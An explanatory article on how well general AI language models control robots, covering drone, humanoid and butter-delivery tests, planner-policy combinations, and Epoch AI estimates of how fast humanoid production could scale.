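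In a similar test with a drone, Claude Fable 5 had to write programs to find and follow a person in an office. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* compared its programs with ones that people had written with the help of AI. Fable 5 matched or beat them at four of five sub-tasks in its best runs, and at three on average. Even its best runs fell short at building a three-dimensional model of the office from video. On the real drone, errors in that model led Fable 5 to fly the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

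Humanoids are harder to control. None of the models that Berman and colleagues tested in July 2026 could get a simulated Unitree G1 to stand up from the floor, either by commanding its joints or by writing a program. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis avoided this problem by giving the simulated G1 a separate controller for balance. Nine models wrote code to make it do ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs at each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months older. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials with a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever they succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms, because the models could not get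 its fingers to grasp it.

### Planning for a robot that can already move

If slow reasoning suits planning, general models should do best when they only have to direct a robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test by the AI company Andon Labs, isolates this ability by using a robot that is easy to control. The robot is a small wheeled platform, similar to a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera and software that handles mapping and driving. Language models had to direct it to deliver butter to someone in another room. The test covered the whole job and five parts of it, such as recognising which package probably held the butter and waiting until the person had taken it.

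The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its 30 runs. Three people who steered the robot from a web page with the same tools averaged 95%, although they had not seen the building or the tasks beforehand. In one task, a person had moved from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. The human operators always did this, but the models never did. More time to think would not have helped when a model didn't realise anything was wrong, and some models also drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels.

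These scores are from the models of autumn 2025, and the warehouse result suggests that navigation has improved since. In HomeBody, a project from Stanford University and Caltech, a newer planner, Astra, directed a physical G1 in a kitchen the robot had not seen before, using five ready-made skills such as grasping and opening drawers. Asked for some medication, Astra searched its stored images, found the right drawer and had the robot hand over the tablets. Berliner Zeitung notes that the robot stood still between actions while Astra computed the next step, and that the team had shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The team did not repeat the Butter-Bench tasks, so the two results can't be compared directly.

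Planners can also make a good policy worse. When Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace the movements that a VLA proposed, every combination did worse on familiar tasks than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview overrode the VLA too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA always failed, Mythos Preview succeeded a significant share of the time.

### How far the "if" is already true

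A general model can already control a stationary arm with a gripper when the objects are simple and there is no time limit, sometimes better than models trained for robots. It cannot yet balance a humanoid, use dexterous fingers or react quickly. Researchers disagree about whether it ever needs to. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that a single large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replied that such a model is too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small one in case its internet connection failed.

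Show-Harness suggests a compromise in which a large model could train a small one, which would then control the robot. Chen and colleagues also used the same 164 demonstrations to train a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and it succeeded in 86 of the 100 trials.

General models could also spread through robotics unusually fast. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a language model to a puppeteer that could operate any internet-connected robot if the robot's owner gave it access to the sensors and motors. Today developers adapt a policy to each type of robot. The language model would need no new hardware, and one update to it would improve every robot it controlled. Isola adds that hackers might exploit the same connection.

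### From office work to physical work

A more ambitious claim is that capable robots will follow within a few years of AI that can do most knowledge work. It matters to anyone who defines AGI by its effect on the economy, since industries that depend on physical labour produce more than a quarter of US GDP. The author of the blog Second Thoughts, who makes the claim, calls the case for it "handwaving". With a last step added, it runs as follows:

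1. Robot software is already improving quickly, thanks to the methods that produced language models.
2. AI that can do most knowledge work can also do much of a robotics engineer's work, so it will speed up the software further and perhaps the hardware too.
3. Once general-purpose robots seem within reach, the prospect of enormous profits will attract enormous investment.
4. Factories will turn the investment into large numbers of robots.

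The recent results with Astra support the first step. The second is also plausible for software. Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation typically use about 1% of the computing power used to train leading AI models in other fields, so developers have plenty of room to scale up. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that a robot could be assembling other robots like itself in less than two years.

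Physical trials take real time, however fast an AI can think. This common objection is serious only for some kinds of trial. To be 95% confident that its robot fails less than once in 5,900 attempts, a company needs about 17,700 attempts without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one robot 295 hours, but 100 robots could finish them in about three. Wear is harder to test in parallel, because running a thousand new robots cannot reveal how worn one will be after three years. Engineers can speed up some wear tests, for instance by bending a wire five times a second, but 20 million bends would still take 46 days. Five rounds of redesign would take nearly eight months, plus the time to make each new version. For a complicated machine, such delays add up to years, though probably not decades.

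Scarce data is a weaker objection than it was, because Astra and Gemini controlled robot arms without any training on those robots. For skills that do need recordings, the shortage should ease, but only as companies build and sell more robots. A robotics executive in California estimated for the Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could collect training data much faster than YouTube gains videos.

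Investment depends on cost as well as ability, since employers have little interest in a robot that costs more than the worker it would replace. Robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people at only 0.3% of them, according to an Anthropic index cited in a summary that accompanies Anthropic and Andon Labs' drone results.

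### Sixteen thousand humanoids

The last step is the easiest to put numbers on. At Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. If that rate held, annual production after t years would be

N(t) = 16,000 × 2^(t/0.5)

It would reach 10 million when 2^(2t) = 625, which gives t = ½ × log₂ 625 ≈ 4.6 years, or around 2030.

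This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because the formula includes no reason for production to keep doubling. Five years later, the same formula gives 10 billion humanoids a year, more than one for every person on Earth. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. Production would take seven years to reach 10 million if it doubled every nine months, and more than nine years if it doubled every year. Denain and Rivière call the present growth "probably anomalous". Production is growing from a tiny number, and few buyers yet want humanoids for useful work.

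So they also examined what would limit production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can be quicker. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with great force. By one estimate, a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers. Suppliers can expand production, since making reducers requires much less precision than making computer chips, but this takes time.

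Denain and Rivière assume that a surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They base these estimates partly on earlier emergencies. American production of fighter planes, for example, was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by 2.8 a year during it. They leave out robots that help to build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few years.

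Billions of people do physical work. At 10 million a year, building one billion humanoids would take a century, so even on the optimistic figures, people would still do most of this work for a long time unless production kept growing well beyond 2030. Other machines could take over part of it sooner. Manufacturers already make about 570,000 robot arms a year, and if Isola is right, a general model could make many existing arms more useful without a new factory. It is therefore much more plausible that capable robots will arrive within a few years than that they will be doing most physical work by then. A definition of AGI based on what a system can do requires only enough robots to test the system fairly.
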